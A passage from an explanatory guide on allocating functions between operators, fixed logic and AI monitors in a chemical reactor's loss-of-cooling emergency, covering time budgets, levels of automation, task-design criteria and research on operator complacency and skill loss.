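| Control room, usual diagnosis | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Control room, slow diagnosis | 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Field valve, usual diagnosis | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 13 | −1 |
| Field valve, slow diagnosis | 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 18 | −6 |

The field valve can't be the last protection, because even the usual diagnosis leaves too little time to reach it. It is even less suitable as a backup to the standby pump. If the operator tries the pump first and it fails, the field path takes at least 14 minutes, plus the time to notice the failure.

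The team could send someone towards the valve at minute 2, before the diagnosis is complete. That person would arrive at minute 8 and could finish at minute 9 if the diagnosis took the usual 4 minutes. If the diagnosis were slow, they would finish at minute 12, after waiting beside a reactor that might be about to run away. The last protection has to work without a diagnosis or anyone walking to the valve. An automatic trip could do this, though the team still has to decide who may change or override it.

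The control room path usually leaves 5 minutes to spare, but none when diagnosis is slow. Even one phone call to a supervisor could then take too long. The team can also use these figures to decide what to buy. In the slow case, a monitor that cut detection from 2 minutes to 1 would leave 1 minute to spare, while a display that cut diagnosis from 9 minutes to 6 would leave 3.

Even with time to spare, people aren't reliable enough to be the only protection. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a typical failure rate for operator action of 1 in 10 demands, and 1 in 100 at best. If cooling failed once every ten years and an operator were the only protection, the typical rate would mean a runaway about once a century. The alarm that prompts the operator must also be reliable enough.

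Analysts of nuclear plants use a similar time budget. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* compares the time available with the time needed to receive a cue, diagnose the problem and carry out the response. One of its inputs is the median response time, which half of responses exceed, so the reactor team should record a slow case beside the usual one. According to GlobalSpec's summary, a US nuclear standard requires designers to allow operators realistic response times and an adequate safety margin.

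The best way to time the walk is to have someone do it in the clothing and breathing equipment that the job requires. For fires that force operators out of a nuclear control room, NRC guidance includes walk-throughs and talk-throughs of the actions they would take elsewhere. Diagnosis is harder to time because nobody can disable the cooling on a live reactor to see how long the crew takes. In *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems*, Hettinger, Kirlik and colleagues (2015) suggest using simulation for petrochemical plants, because field trials with fewer staff or poor communications are often impractical and unethical.

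### The function table

The team can now combine the functions, the information and the minutes in the table below. The time shown for each function is the 12 minutes minus the time needed for the other functions.

| Function | Information needed | Time available | Consequence of a miss | Consequence of a false intervention | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that cooling has failed | Coolant flow, pump status, reactor temperature | 7 minutes if diagnosis takes 4; 2 if it takes 9 | Nobody starts looking for the cause | Time wasted on a healthy reactor; less trust in the next alarm | High: the operator can dismiss the alarm |
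| Find the cause | Pump power, valve positions, pressure in the coil | 9 minutes before starting the pump; 3 before walking to the valve | No remedy, or a late one | The wrong remedy | Partial: the operator can think again but has lost the time |
| Start the standby pump | Pump ready to run; coil intact | 6 minutes after a usual diagnosis; 1 after a slow one | The temperature keeps rising | Some overcooling; water in the reactor if the coil leaks | High, unless the coil leaks |
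| Open the hand valve | A safe route, the right valve, radio contact | The same 6 minutes or 1, for a job that takes 7 | No emergency water | Overcooling, and a person sent into danger for nothing | Moderate: someone has to go back and close it |
| Stop the reaction as a last protection | Reactor temperature from an independent sensor | Complete before minute 12, with or without a diagnosis | A runaway and possibly a toxic release | A ruined batch and an unnecessary restart | None for the batch |
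| Return to normal running | Proof of repair; steady temperature and flow | Hours | Lost production | A second loss of cooling if the restart is too early | Moderate: the operator can stop again |

The team can use the last three columns to decide how much evidence each action should require. Starting the standby pump does little harm if the cooling was fine, and the operator can turn the pump off again. So she could start it as soon as the alarm sounds, which would restore cooling by minute 3 and leave 9 minutes to find the cause. The exception is a leaking coil, a case the team identified using the STPA questions. If a pressure reading could rule out a leak in 1 minute, she could still restore cooling by minute 4.

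The last protection might inject a chemical that stops the reaction and ruins the batch. One doubtful reading at minute 2 doesn't justify losing the batch. Near minute 12, the possible release outweighs that loss, so it makes sense to inject the chemical without waiting for certainty.

### Written procedures and actual work

The numbers in the budget should come from the work people actually do, which may differ from the written procedure. Human Reliability's *Human factors safety critical task analysis (SCTA)* distinguishes the work in the written instructions from the work people are willing to describe. People may leave out anything that breaks the official rules.

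Suppose the reactor procedure tells the operator to check a second display as soon as the low-flow alarm sounds. But the alarm also sounds whenever someone cleans a filter, so operators silence it and wait to see whether it comes back. Detection would take 2 minutes if they followed the procedure, but it may actually take 4. If diagnosis is also slow, the control room path would then take 14 minutes.

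Departures from procedure can also help. Naikar and Elix describe a US fire department with a rule against attacking a fire from opposite sides, because one crew can push the flames towards the other. A firefighter nevertheless described an incident in which opposing hoses were the main tactic. The department accepted such improvisation when it served its goals and was unlikely to hurt anyone. No procedure can cover every complication, so removing all room for judgement may prevent a recovery that would have worked.

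Even skilled workers may not know what information they rely on. In an experiment Annett saw, researchers blocked different sources of information and found that an operator was unconsciously judging the process by the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. An interview would probably have missed this, and moving the job to a quiet control room would have removed the cue.

The team should therefore watch the work, interview people from several shifts and have operators talk through the cooling failure step by step. Managers need to promise that nobody will be punished for describing a shortcut. The team can then decide whether to write each shortcut into the procedure or restore the check it skips.

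### Rows for other conditions

The first budget assumes steady daytime operation, working instruments and a standby pump ready to start. Other conditions change the times, the available actions or both. The figures below are also invented.

| Condition | What changes | Path affected | Total | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Flows are already changing, so detection takes 5 minutes | Control room, usual diagnosis | 10 | 2 |
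| Maintenance | The standby pump is out for repair | Field valve, usual diagnosis | 13 | −1 |
| Degraded sensor | The flow meter sticks at a healthy value; detection takes 5 minutes and diagnosis 9 | Control room | 15 | −3 |
| Night shift | One field operator covers the whole site and needs 10 minutes to reach the valve | Field valve, usual diagnosis | 17 | −5 |

Start-up needs its own row because its normal pattern differs from that of steady running. An alarm set for steady running may sound constantly during start-up, which tempts people to switch it off. An AI monitor may have learned from months of steady running and only a few start-ups. The 12-minute window may also change, since it depends on how much unreacted material is in the vessel.

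Maintenance can remove an action from the list. While the standby pump is disassembled, the control room response that usually takes 7 minutes is unavailable. The repair may also put a technician close to the reactor, which would make a miss more harmful.

Degraded sensors should have a row for each important measurement, because a false reading can be worse than a missing one. A blank display prompts someone to investigate, but if a flow meter is stuck at a normal reading, the operator sees no sign of trouble until the temperature becomes abnormal. She then has to work out which instrument is wrong, so the row is based on a slow diagnosis. An AI monitor may not help if it uses the same flow meter.

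At night, fewer people may be available to check a warning, and the engineer who knows the reactor may be asleep at home. UKOPA (2025), the British association of onshore pipeline operators, includes staffing, shift arrangements and communication at shift handover in its list of human factors after the 2005 Buncefield fuel depot explosion. If an outgoing operator forgets to mention a doubtful flow meter, the next shift could take several minutes longer to diagnose a problem.

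The staffing figure must also allow for other demands on the crew. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* warns that a major process trip or extreme weather can create so much work that the team struggles to detect, diagnose or respond to a later hazard. For example, the field operator may be dealing with a flooded pump house when the reactor loses cooling.

Conditions can also coincide. If the standby pump is out for repair on a night shift, only the field path remains, and it takes 17 minutes. Operator training would not reduce that to 12 minutes. The plant would need another means of cooling, or should not start the reaction until the pump is back in service.

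## Choosing who does what

The reactor's function table lists the tasks and the minutes available for each, but it doesn't yet assign them to people or machines. Grote and colleagues describe four rules that design teams use to make that choice. The table below applies each rule to starting the standby pump.

| Rule | How it treats people | Who starts the standby pump |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest agent | As a cost, like the machines | The operator, if she is on shift anyway and software would cost extra |
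| Automate everything possible | As a source of error | Software, with the operator left to handle whatever it can't |
| Best performer | As the machine's competitor | Whichever does it faster and more reliably in a test |
| Complementary | As a resource with different strengths | Software, designed so that the operator can see why it acted, stop it and do the job herself |

Giving each task to the cheapest agent leaves out losses that are hard to quantify, such as the know-how that operators lose. If software starts a pump for three years, the operator gets out of practice, but this won't appear in any budget until the software fails.

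Automating everything possible leaves people with the abnormal conditions, as Bainbridge described. Feigh and Pritchett (2014) warn in *Requirements for effective function allocation* that the automation also gives little support in those conditions, when people generally need it most. Under either rule, the operator's job is a by-product of technical decisions.

The best-performer rule at least takes into account what people can do, and it is common. According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most allocation methods start by comparing the capabilities of people and automation, and only then consider cost, regulations and workers' health and safety.

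### The Fitts list and the impossible supervisor

The best-known comparison dates from 1951. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, traces it to a US National Research Council committee that was preparing for a national air traffic control system. It carries the name of the psychologist Paul Fitts. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...*, a review by staff of the US nuclear regulator that has not been through peer review, give the original list:

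| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what matters | Deductive reasoning and computation |
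| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A team can use this list to catch obvious mistakes, such as asking an operator to repeat the same calculation every minute. Treating the list as a complete method causes problems.

Suppose the reactor's temperature changes so quickly that the coolant flow needs correcting every two seconds. People can't do this, so the best-performer rule assigns the job to a controller. The company still wants a person to be responsible, so it asks the operator to supervise. To catch a wrong correction in time, she would have to work out the right one within two seconds, which people can't do. Grote and colleagues give this as a particular danger of the best-performer rule. If designers automate control because people can't do it, people may also be unable to supervise it in real time.

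The operator could supervise something slower, such as whether the temperature has drifted over the last ten minutes, while a separate trip protects against faster failures. But a team that compares people and machines one function at a time may never consider this, because supervision only becomes a task after the team has automated control. Feigh and Pritchett point out that Fitts himself suggested the reverse, with machines monitoring people.

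### Complementary allocation

Complementary allocation is based on qualitative differences between people and technology. Grote and colleagues say that people are good at solving ill-defined problems creatively, while technology handles well-defined ones efficiently. The aim is for the two together to do something neither could do alone. Designers have to create jobs that keep people competent and motivated, because people can't contribute their strengths otherwise.

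Cummings adapts a scheme by Jens Rasmussen to find where the well-defined work ends. Skill-based work is a practised response to an error signal, such as holding an aircraft at its altitude. Rule-based work means choosing and following a procedure. Knowledge-based work means forming a plan from an understanding of the system. Cummings adds a fourth category, expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge in very different conditions. Her case for automation is strongest for skills and weakens as uncertainty grows, because automation depends on its sensors and on the variables its designers thought to include.

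Automated mining trucks show how well skill-based automation can work. According to Cummings, they drive so consistently that engineers have to program in some variation, or the trucks wear ruts that make the road hard for other vehicles to use.

In the reactor, holding the temperature steady is a skill-based task, and starting the standby pump when the flow drops is a rule-based one. Working out why the flow looks normal while the temperature climbs is knowledge-based. A flow meter stuck at a normal reading can turn the rule-based task into a knowledge-based one. A team that allocated the task from its written description would probably miss this.

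Writing about airline cockpits in *How to make the most of your human*, Schutte (2017) argues that designers should first establish why they need a human at all, then assign functions to suit that role, and use automation to help with specific weaknesses in how the person performs it. If the reactor needs an operator mainly to handle failures nobody foresaw, she has to stay familiar with the process. That could justify leaving her a task that software does slightly better.

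### Ten levels and four stages

People and machines usually share a function. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation to describe how it can be divided between them. The right-hand column applies each level to a loss of cooling.

| Level | What the computer does | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator works out the response and carries it out |
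| 2 | Offers every alternative | It lists all the possible responses |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists the standby pump and the emergency water |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the standby pump |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It starts the pump when she presses a button |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it in time | It starts the pump after 30 seconds unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It starts the pump and tells her |
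| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It starts the pump and keeps a log that she can open |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | It tells her only if its program rates the event as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It starts the pump and accepts no instructions |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal in an emergency. If the operator is busy with another alarm and doesn't respond, a level 6 system restores cooling to the reactor and a level 5 system doesn't. Level 6 suits actions that do little harm when they are unnecessary.

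Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) extended the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In their model, automation can act at four stages, and each can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A designer first considers how each choice affects mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, then considers reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

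Stage and level together give the degree of automation. It rises when automation reaches a later stage or gains more authority at a stage it has already reached. Here are four designs for the reactor in ascending order:

| Design | Acquire | Analyse | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow display | High | None | None | None |
| Monitor that names a likely cause | High | High | None | None |
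| Monitor that also recommends the pump | High | High | Level 4 | None |
| Monitor that starts the pump and reports it | High | High | Level 7 | High |

Some designs can't be ranked by their overall degree of automation. For example, a relay that starts the pump whenever the flow is low acts entirely on its own but does almost no analysis, while a monitor may diagnose faults very well but be unable to control the pump. Ranking the two requires deciding how much each stage counts, so a specification should give the level of automation at every stage instead of a single number.

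### Whether automation replaces work or changes it

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject dividing work by substitution. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at" and is a nickname for the Fitts list. They argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a better list of who does what won't help. They ask instead how people and automation can get along together.

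Suppose a plant operator scans the trends every few minutes, so she knows that a cooling pump has been running rough since Tuesday. If cooling fails, she takes 2 minutes to detect the failure, 4 to diagnose it and 1 to start the standby pump, for a total of 7. The plant then buys an AI monitor that cuts detection to 1 minute, and she stops scanning. Now when cooling fails, she has to catch up on the pump's recent history, so diagnosis takes 6 minutes and the total rises to 8. Comparing the monitor with the operator on detection alone would not reveal this delay.

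*On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) makes the same case about ships' bridges, using the grounding of the *Royal Majesty* as its crew saw it. Owners often introduce automation for quantitative gains, such as less workload or fewer human errors, and find that it also changes the work in other ways. Both papers are about conventional automation.

The levels have a reasonable defence. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted Dekker and Woods's premise two years before those two wrote. They stated that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and gave this as a reason to choose levels carefully. Cummings concedes that engineers can misuse a list of strengths to justify replacing people, but she taught engineers for more than a decade and found that they want some way to decide which functions to share. She says the levels were never meant as rigid criteria and gave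 engineers a language for discussing competing designs.

A shared language doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, though. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher David Kaber, agree with him that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The labels can also mislead. Feigh and Pritchett note that operators who are too busy to judge a suggestion from a system at a low level of automation may in effect take it as a command, while operators may constantly override a system at a high level.

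Dekker and Woods seem right that a team can't predict the operator's new job by subtracting the automated tasks from her old one. But the supplier still has to know whether the software may start the pump without permission, and the ten levels of automation are a good way to specify that. The team needs a different method to assess the operator's new job.

### KOMPASS

KOMPASS, the Swiss method mentioned earlier, was designed to divide tasks in automated work so that people and machines complement each other (Grote, Ryser and colleagues, 2000). It has 18 criteria at three levels. The questions beside the criteria apply them to the reactor.

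| Level | Criterion | Question for the reactor team |
|---|---|---|
| Human-machine interaction | Process transparency | Can the operator see what the automation is doing and predict what it will do next? |
| | Dynamic coupling | How far can she choose when and how to attend to the process? |
| | Decision authority | Which decisions are hers and which belong to the software? |
| | Flexibility | Can she take back a function or hand one over? |
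| Human task | Task completeness | Does she plan, act and check the result, or only approve? |
| | Planning and decision-making | Does the job call for any real decisions on an ordinary day? |
| | Communication | Does it bring her into contact with field operators and engineers? |
| | Learning and development | Will she understand the reactor better in a year? |
| | Variety | Does she do more than watch one screen? |
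| | Transparency of work flow | Does she know what happens before and after her part? |
| | Influence over working conditions | Can she get a badly placed display moved? |
| | Temporal flexibility | Can she put off a routine check when an alarm sounds? |
| Work system | Task completeness | Does the shift run the whole process, including recovery? |
| | Independence | Can it deal with a fault without waiting for another department? |
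| | Fit between regulation requirements and opportunities | Where the shift has to correct a disturbance, does it have the means? |
| | Polyvalence | Can more than one person do each critical job? |
| | Autonomy of work groups | Can the shift divide its own routine work? |
| | Boundary regulation by superiors | Does the manager secure spare parts and staff, or interfere in the control room? |

The criteria for human-machine interaction are all meant to give the operator control over the technology. She can only control a process that she understands, can predict and can influence. The criteria for the human task exist because people lose skill and motivation in fragmented jobs. The criteria for the work system apply the coal-face lesson that disturbances should be corrected at their source.

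The design process has four phases. First, the team decides who takes part and what they can change. Experts then analyse the existing work. For the reactor, they would watch several shifts and rate them against the criteria. Next, the participants examine their own approach to the design. They might find that the control engineer has been treating the operators as a risk, while the operators see the software as a way to cut jobs. Finally, they turn the criteria into design requirements. For example, "process transparency" could become a requirement that the display show which reading caused the software to start the pump.

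Grote and colleagues are cautious about bringing assumptions about good work into these discussions, because such assumptions can disrupt a democratic process and provoke resistance. The criteria can also conflict. Keeping the operator's task complete might mean that she starts the pump herself, while software is better suited to the time limit. The team can use KOMPASS to identify this conflict, but they need a firmer test to decide which allocations are unacceptable.

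### Five requirements for any allocation

Feigh and Pritchett offer a test of five requirements that any allocation should meet, rather than looking for a single best one. They drew the requirements from a literature review and from problems in real operations, mostly with conventional automation in aviation.

1. **Each agent can do each function it receives.** The test should include abnormal conditions. It should also consider responsibility, because the operator stays accountable for the outcome even when the software has the authority to act. If she can't judge whether it is right, she has to trust it without good grounds.
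2. **Each agent can do all its functions together.** Automation often lowers the average workload and still creates sudden peaks. When an air traffic controller changes a flight's route, for instance, the crew may have to reprogram the autopilot while answering the controller and finding new charts. A person's functions should also form a coherent role, drawing on the same information and serving goals that she recognises.
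3. **The agents can coordinate with reasonable effort.** Dividing a task creates new work, such as explaining, waiting and handing over. Automation tends to interrupt at bad moments because it can't sense, as a colleague might, that someone is busy.
4. **The allocation fits the way the work unfolds.** A pilot who controls an aircraft's pitch while software controls its thrust has to keep compensating for the software, because pitch and speed affect each other. Splitting the reactor's coolant flow from its feed rate could cause the same problem.
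5. **The team chooses the allocation deliberately, and early.** Once a company has paid for the technology, it tends to deal with a bad allocation through procedures and training.

Many of these failures show up only in detailed simulation or actual operation, according to a companion paper, *Modeling human-automation function allocation*. Johnson's report to NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, turned the requirements into measures, including how often automation interrupts the pilot and how long the pilot's workload stays at its limit. The project simulated aircraft arrivals under four allocations, from highly automated to mostly manual. It combined these with three ways of managing attention, four scenarios and three limits on workload, for a total of 144 combinations. It also counted the extra monitoring a pilot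 takes on when the automation has authority for a function but the pilot is still responsible for it, which a staffing plan can easily leave out.

### Fixed, adaptive and alternative arrangements

The allocations described so far are fixed. Adaptive automation changes the allocation during operation, for example by taking over a task when the operator becomes overloaded. Dickerson and colleagues report potential benefits for performance, situation awareness and workload, but also a gap in the guidance for nuclear plants. US guidance adequately covers some aspects, such as monitoring and failure detection, but a review found it insufficient on what triggers a change in allocation and how the operator's role shifts.

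It is difficult to choose what should trigger a change in who does a task. Hancock and Scallen (1997), in *Triggering Dynamic Function Allocation*, discuss whether the machine should be able to make the change, for instance by monitoring for critical events. If software takes over the coolant flow because the operator is overloaded, it does so when she is least likely to notice, but if the decision is hers, she has to make it when she has no attention to spare. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human automation interaction research*, review methods of classifying the operator's state. An automatic trigger might use these methods, but a wrong estimate would then change who controls the plant. Feigh and Pritchett add that changing the allocation makes the work less predictable for people already dealing with unexpected events.

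Naikar and Elix propose a different kind of flexibility, in which designers work out the whole set of workable arrangements and then design displays, training and automation to support all of them. They base this on field studies of human teams. During complex operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, junior personnel with the right information make critical decisions without waiting for approval, despite the formal hierarchy. Surgical teams agree on only a general division of tasks beforehand and reassign tasks as the operation unfolds. In a US fire department, authority can pass to whoever has the relevant expertise, while the formal ranks stay the same.

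These studies show that good teams reorganise themselves, and that a design that prevented this would probably do harm. They don't show that designing a set of arrangements improves safety, and Naikar and Elix call for work to validate the idea. A twelve-minute emergency also leaves little time to negotiate who does what. If two people can start the pump, each may assume the other has. The reactor team could prepare a few arrangements, one for each row of its table of conditions, and name a person responsible for each critical action in every arrangement. The shift would announce a change of arrangement, as it would announce that a pump is out of service.

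### Which old assumptions AI has overturned

Several entries in the left-hand column of the Fitts list are no longer generally true. Machines can now find patterns in images, sound and plant data, and can store and retrieve far more than any person can. Dickerson and colleagues say that newer technologies rival or exceed human performance in some tasks once considered uniquely human, and they question whether the list has a role in future allocation. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, described earlier, a language model diagnosed faults that a table of rules could not, which is inductive work that the list assigns to people.

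Other limits have weakened but remain. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) describes learned systems that perform well on tasks they weren't explicitly trained for, which older automation could not do, but it warns that rare combinations of conditions are hard to learn. Runaway reactions should be rare, so a plant will have few real examples for training or testing a monitor.

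The argument about supervision gets stronger as machines improve. The 2023 paper gives the example of chess and Go grandmasters who could not tell, at least in time, whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake. Levels 2 to 6 depend on a person being able to judge what the machine proposes. If she can't, her approval adds little protection. The paper also casts doubt on levels 7 to 10, because AI can fail or produce false output and so shouldn't run unsupervised. It recommends that people and machines solve problems together. In a study it cites on scheduling military transport, changing circumstances usually made the computer's options obsolete. When people could adjust the settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone.

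Workload and responsibility also remain problems however capable the AI becomes. An operator dealing with three other alarms still has to attend to the AI's diagnosis, even if it is perfect, and remains accountable for the reactor. The team should therefore keep its checks on the operator's whole job, though it can retest any assumption about what machines can do whenever it considers a new product.

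### Completing the reactor table

The reactor team starts by screening each function for hard limits. Dickerson and colleagues suggest asking whether full automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. They say the answer to both is rarely yes.

The last protection has to stop the reaction before minute 12 without waiting for a diagnosis, so the team gives it to an automatic trip with fixed logic and its own temperature sensor. The chemical that stops the reaction could drain into the vessel by gravity, without a pump. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a valve left closed after maintenance can defeat a passive system, so a technician still has to check the valve after every maintenance job.

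The hand valve fails the screen because a person can't reach it in time and software can't turn it. The allocation therefore leads the team to set a technical requirement: the valve needs a motor so that the operator can open it from the control room in 1 minute.

The complementary rule is to give well-defined work to fixed logic. Starting the standby pump is well-defined once a pressure reading has ruled out a leaking coil, so fixed logic checks the pressure and starts the pump, restoring cooling by minute 4. If the coil is leaking, the logic leaves the pump off, and the operator can stop the reaction herself or leave that to the trip.

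The rules give different answers on who should find the cause. In an invented example, the team tests an AI monitor and its operators on 100 simulated cooling failures, 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar.

| Who diagnoses | Familiar failures right (of 90) | Unfamiliar failures right (of 10) | Total | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitor | 86 | 3 | 89 | 1 minute |
| Operator | 77 | 7 | 84 | 4 minutes |

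The best-performer rule assigns diagnosis to the monitor, which is faster and more often right. The complementary rule assigns it to the operator, with the monitor's help. If she accepted the monitor's answer for familiar failures and relied on her own for unfamiliar ones, together they would get 86 + 7 = 93 right. This depends on her recognising which failures are unfamiliar. If she always accepts the monitor's answer, the total stays at 89, and her own ability to diagnose failures will probably decline.

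The team chooses the complementary allocation, provided the monitor shows her the readings that don't fit its answer, since these are her best clue that something unusual is happening. The extra 3 minutes are acceptable because the pump usually restores cooling before she has finished. If the team couldn't automate the pump, the monitor's speed would matter more.

The last step is to add up each agent's work in the worst case, when the standby pump fails to start. The operator has 10 minutes between the alarm at minute 2 and the runaway at minute 12. She needs 4 minutes for diagnosis, 2 to check the pump and the temperature, 1 to warn the field operator to stay clear, and 1 to open the emergency valve. Acknowledging the monitor's six updates, at 20 seconds each, takes the remaining 2 minutes. So the team removes the acknowledgements and has the supervisor radio the warning to the field operator,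 which cuts her total to 7 minutes. If diagnosis took 9 minutes, she would need 12 in total, and the trip would stop the reaction before she finished, losing the batch but preventing a runaway.

| Function | Hard limit | Who does it | What the others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that cooling has failed | 7 minutes, or 2 if diagnosis is slow | Fixed low-flow alarm | The AI monitor compares pump power and temperature, in case the flow meter is wrong |
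| Find the cause | Full automation not achievable | Operator | The AI monitor ranks the causes and shows conflicting readings |
| Start the standby pump | Never with a leaking coil | Fixed logic | The operator can start or stop it by hand |
| Open the emergency valve | The walk takes too long | Operator, once the valve has a motor | The supervisor keeps the field operator clear |
| Stop the reaction | Before minute 12, with or without a diagnosis | Automatic trip | The operator can stop it earlier; a technician checks the valves |
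| Return to normal running | Proof of repair | Operator and field operator | An engineer reviews the cause; the AI monitor looks for a repeat |

The table describes a day shift when the plant is running steadily. On a night shift without a supervisor, the radio call goes back to the operator, and her total rises to 8 minutes. During start-up, when flows are already changing, the team might have the AI monitor advise only the engineer until it has a track record on start-ups. While the standby pump is out for repair, the emergency valve is the only way to restore cooling, so the plant should not begin a batch until someone has tested the valve's motor.

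## When people monitor automation

On an ordinary day, the reactor allocation leaves the operator very little to do. But if the standby pump doesn't start, she has to find the cause and choose a remedy within minutes. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) explains why having so little to do on ordinary days makes such a failure harder to handle.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote about conventional automation in process plants and aircraft. Her paper is an argument from earlier research and industrial experience, not an experiment. It starts from what an operator gains by running a process by hand:

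1. **Practice.** She makes small corrections all day, so she learns how far to turn a control and how long to wait for the effect.
2. **Knowledge of the process.** She sees the result of each correction, and this feedback teaches her how the reactor behaves.
3. **A current picture.** She knows what the temperature has been doing for the last hour because she has been the one holding it steady.

Once an automatic controller makes the corrections, the operator loses all three. When the controller fails, she needs all three at once, and the failure is likely to be unusual.

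Operators need time to rebuild their understanding of what a plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that process operators often came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift started to get a feel for the plant's state, whereas operators at the reactor have 12 minutes for everything.

Operators lose practice at handling failures faster than a design team might expect. If cooling fails twice a year and five shift teams share the work, each team handles a failure about once every two and a half years. If fixed logic handles nine failures out of ten, each team handles one by hand about once every 25 years, so some operators will retire without ever having done it.

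Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. She also pointed out that the people monitoring automated plants at the time had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. A plant that installs an AI monitor this year will probably test it with operators who have years of experience working without one, so the results could look better than those the plant will achieve in ten years' time.

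### Four problems that look alike

At least four different problems can keep people from noticing what automation is doing, and each has its own observable sign. People often call any such failure "complacency."

| Problem | What happens | How quickly | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining vigilance | Attention fades during an uneventful watch | Within an hour | The operator misses more signals, or responds more slowly, late in the watch |
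| Automation complacency | She checks the automation less than its reliability warrants | Over days or months of good performance | She rarely opens the raw readings and misses an error they would have revealed |
| Loss of situation awareness | She no longer knows the state of the process, what it means or what comes next | Within minutes | When someone pauses a simulation and asks, she gives wrong or outdated values |
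| Loss of skill | She can no longer do the task well by hand | Over months or years | She is slow or inaccurate in a simulator without the automation, even when alert and fully briefed |

Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Telling the operator to concentrate harder is therefore unlikely to help.

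The four problems can be hard to tell apart afterwards. If the reactor operator responds four minutes late to a fall in coolant flow, the plant's log shows the same delay whichever problem caused it. An investigator would have to find out how long she had been on watch, which displays she had opened, what she believed the flow to be, and how well she handles the same failure in a simulator. The cause matters because extra practice won't help an operator who was skilled but had stopped checking the displays.

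Complacency is the easiest problem to misdiagnose, because checking less can be sensible. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation* (2015), cite an eye-tracking study in which operators adjusted their monitoring to the automation's reliability. Suppose an AI monitor gives one wrong diagnosis in 1,000 and each check takes 2 minutes. An operator who checked every diagnosis would spend about 33 hours for each error she found. That could be worthwhile if the error might lead to a runaway reaction, but it would hardly be worthwhile if the error would only send someone to inspect a working fan.

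### The lumberjack effect

Experiments on these problems usually compare several degrees of automation and then make the automation fail. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had 30 people perform a simulated control task. The computer could take over various parts of the work: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. The automation was conventional and failed several times during the trials.

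Automating the last part, carrying out the chosen option, helped people most while everything worked, but it also made recovery worse when the automation failed. The same risk applies to the reactor, where fixed logic starts the pump and the operator may be slow to take over if it doesn't.

In their other results, more automation was not always worse for the person. When the computer chose the option, participants reported less workload and had better situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly. People and the computer did significantly worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone.

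Single experiments of this kind are small and often disagree. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), summarise a 2014 meta-analysis they wrote with others, which covered 18 experiments. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) The meta-analysis tested whether more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

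The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, and again by how well people performed. Conditions that did not differ significantly got tied ranks. A statistic called Kendall's tau compares the two rankings. It is +1 if performance rose with every step in automation, −1 if it fell with every step, and 0 if there was no overall trend.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increased |
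|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | People and automation together did better |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | People did worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Awareness fell |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | Workload fell, though the result was borderline |

The first result is fairly solid, but studies disagree a good deal on the others. Nine experiments measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down. Five found that more automation made this worse, three found essentially no relationship and one found a slight improvement. Among experiments that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

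The meta-analysis also suggested that danger increases at the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the benefit in normal running rose to +0.68 and the harm after failure to −0.90. Designers could take this as a reason to let an AI monitor diagnose problems but not recommend actions. However, the −0.90 is weakly supported because only two of the six experiments contributed to it.

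Ranking also discards the size of differences. An experiment in which people took two seconds longer to recover can count the same as one in which they lost control completely, provided both differences were significant. The meta-analysis can therefore show the direction of an effect but not how many minutes a plant should allow for it.

### Whether the effect reaches trained operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Commercial pilots took part in one and air traffic controllers in another. The other two used military personnel, some of whom were doing tasks outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning found little support for the lumberjack effect in these four experiments.

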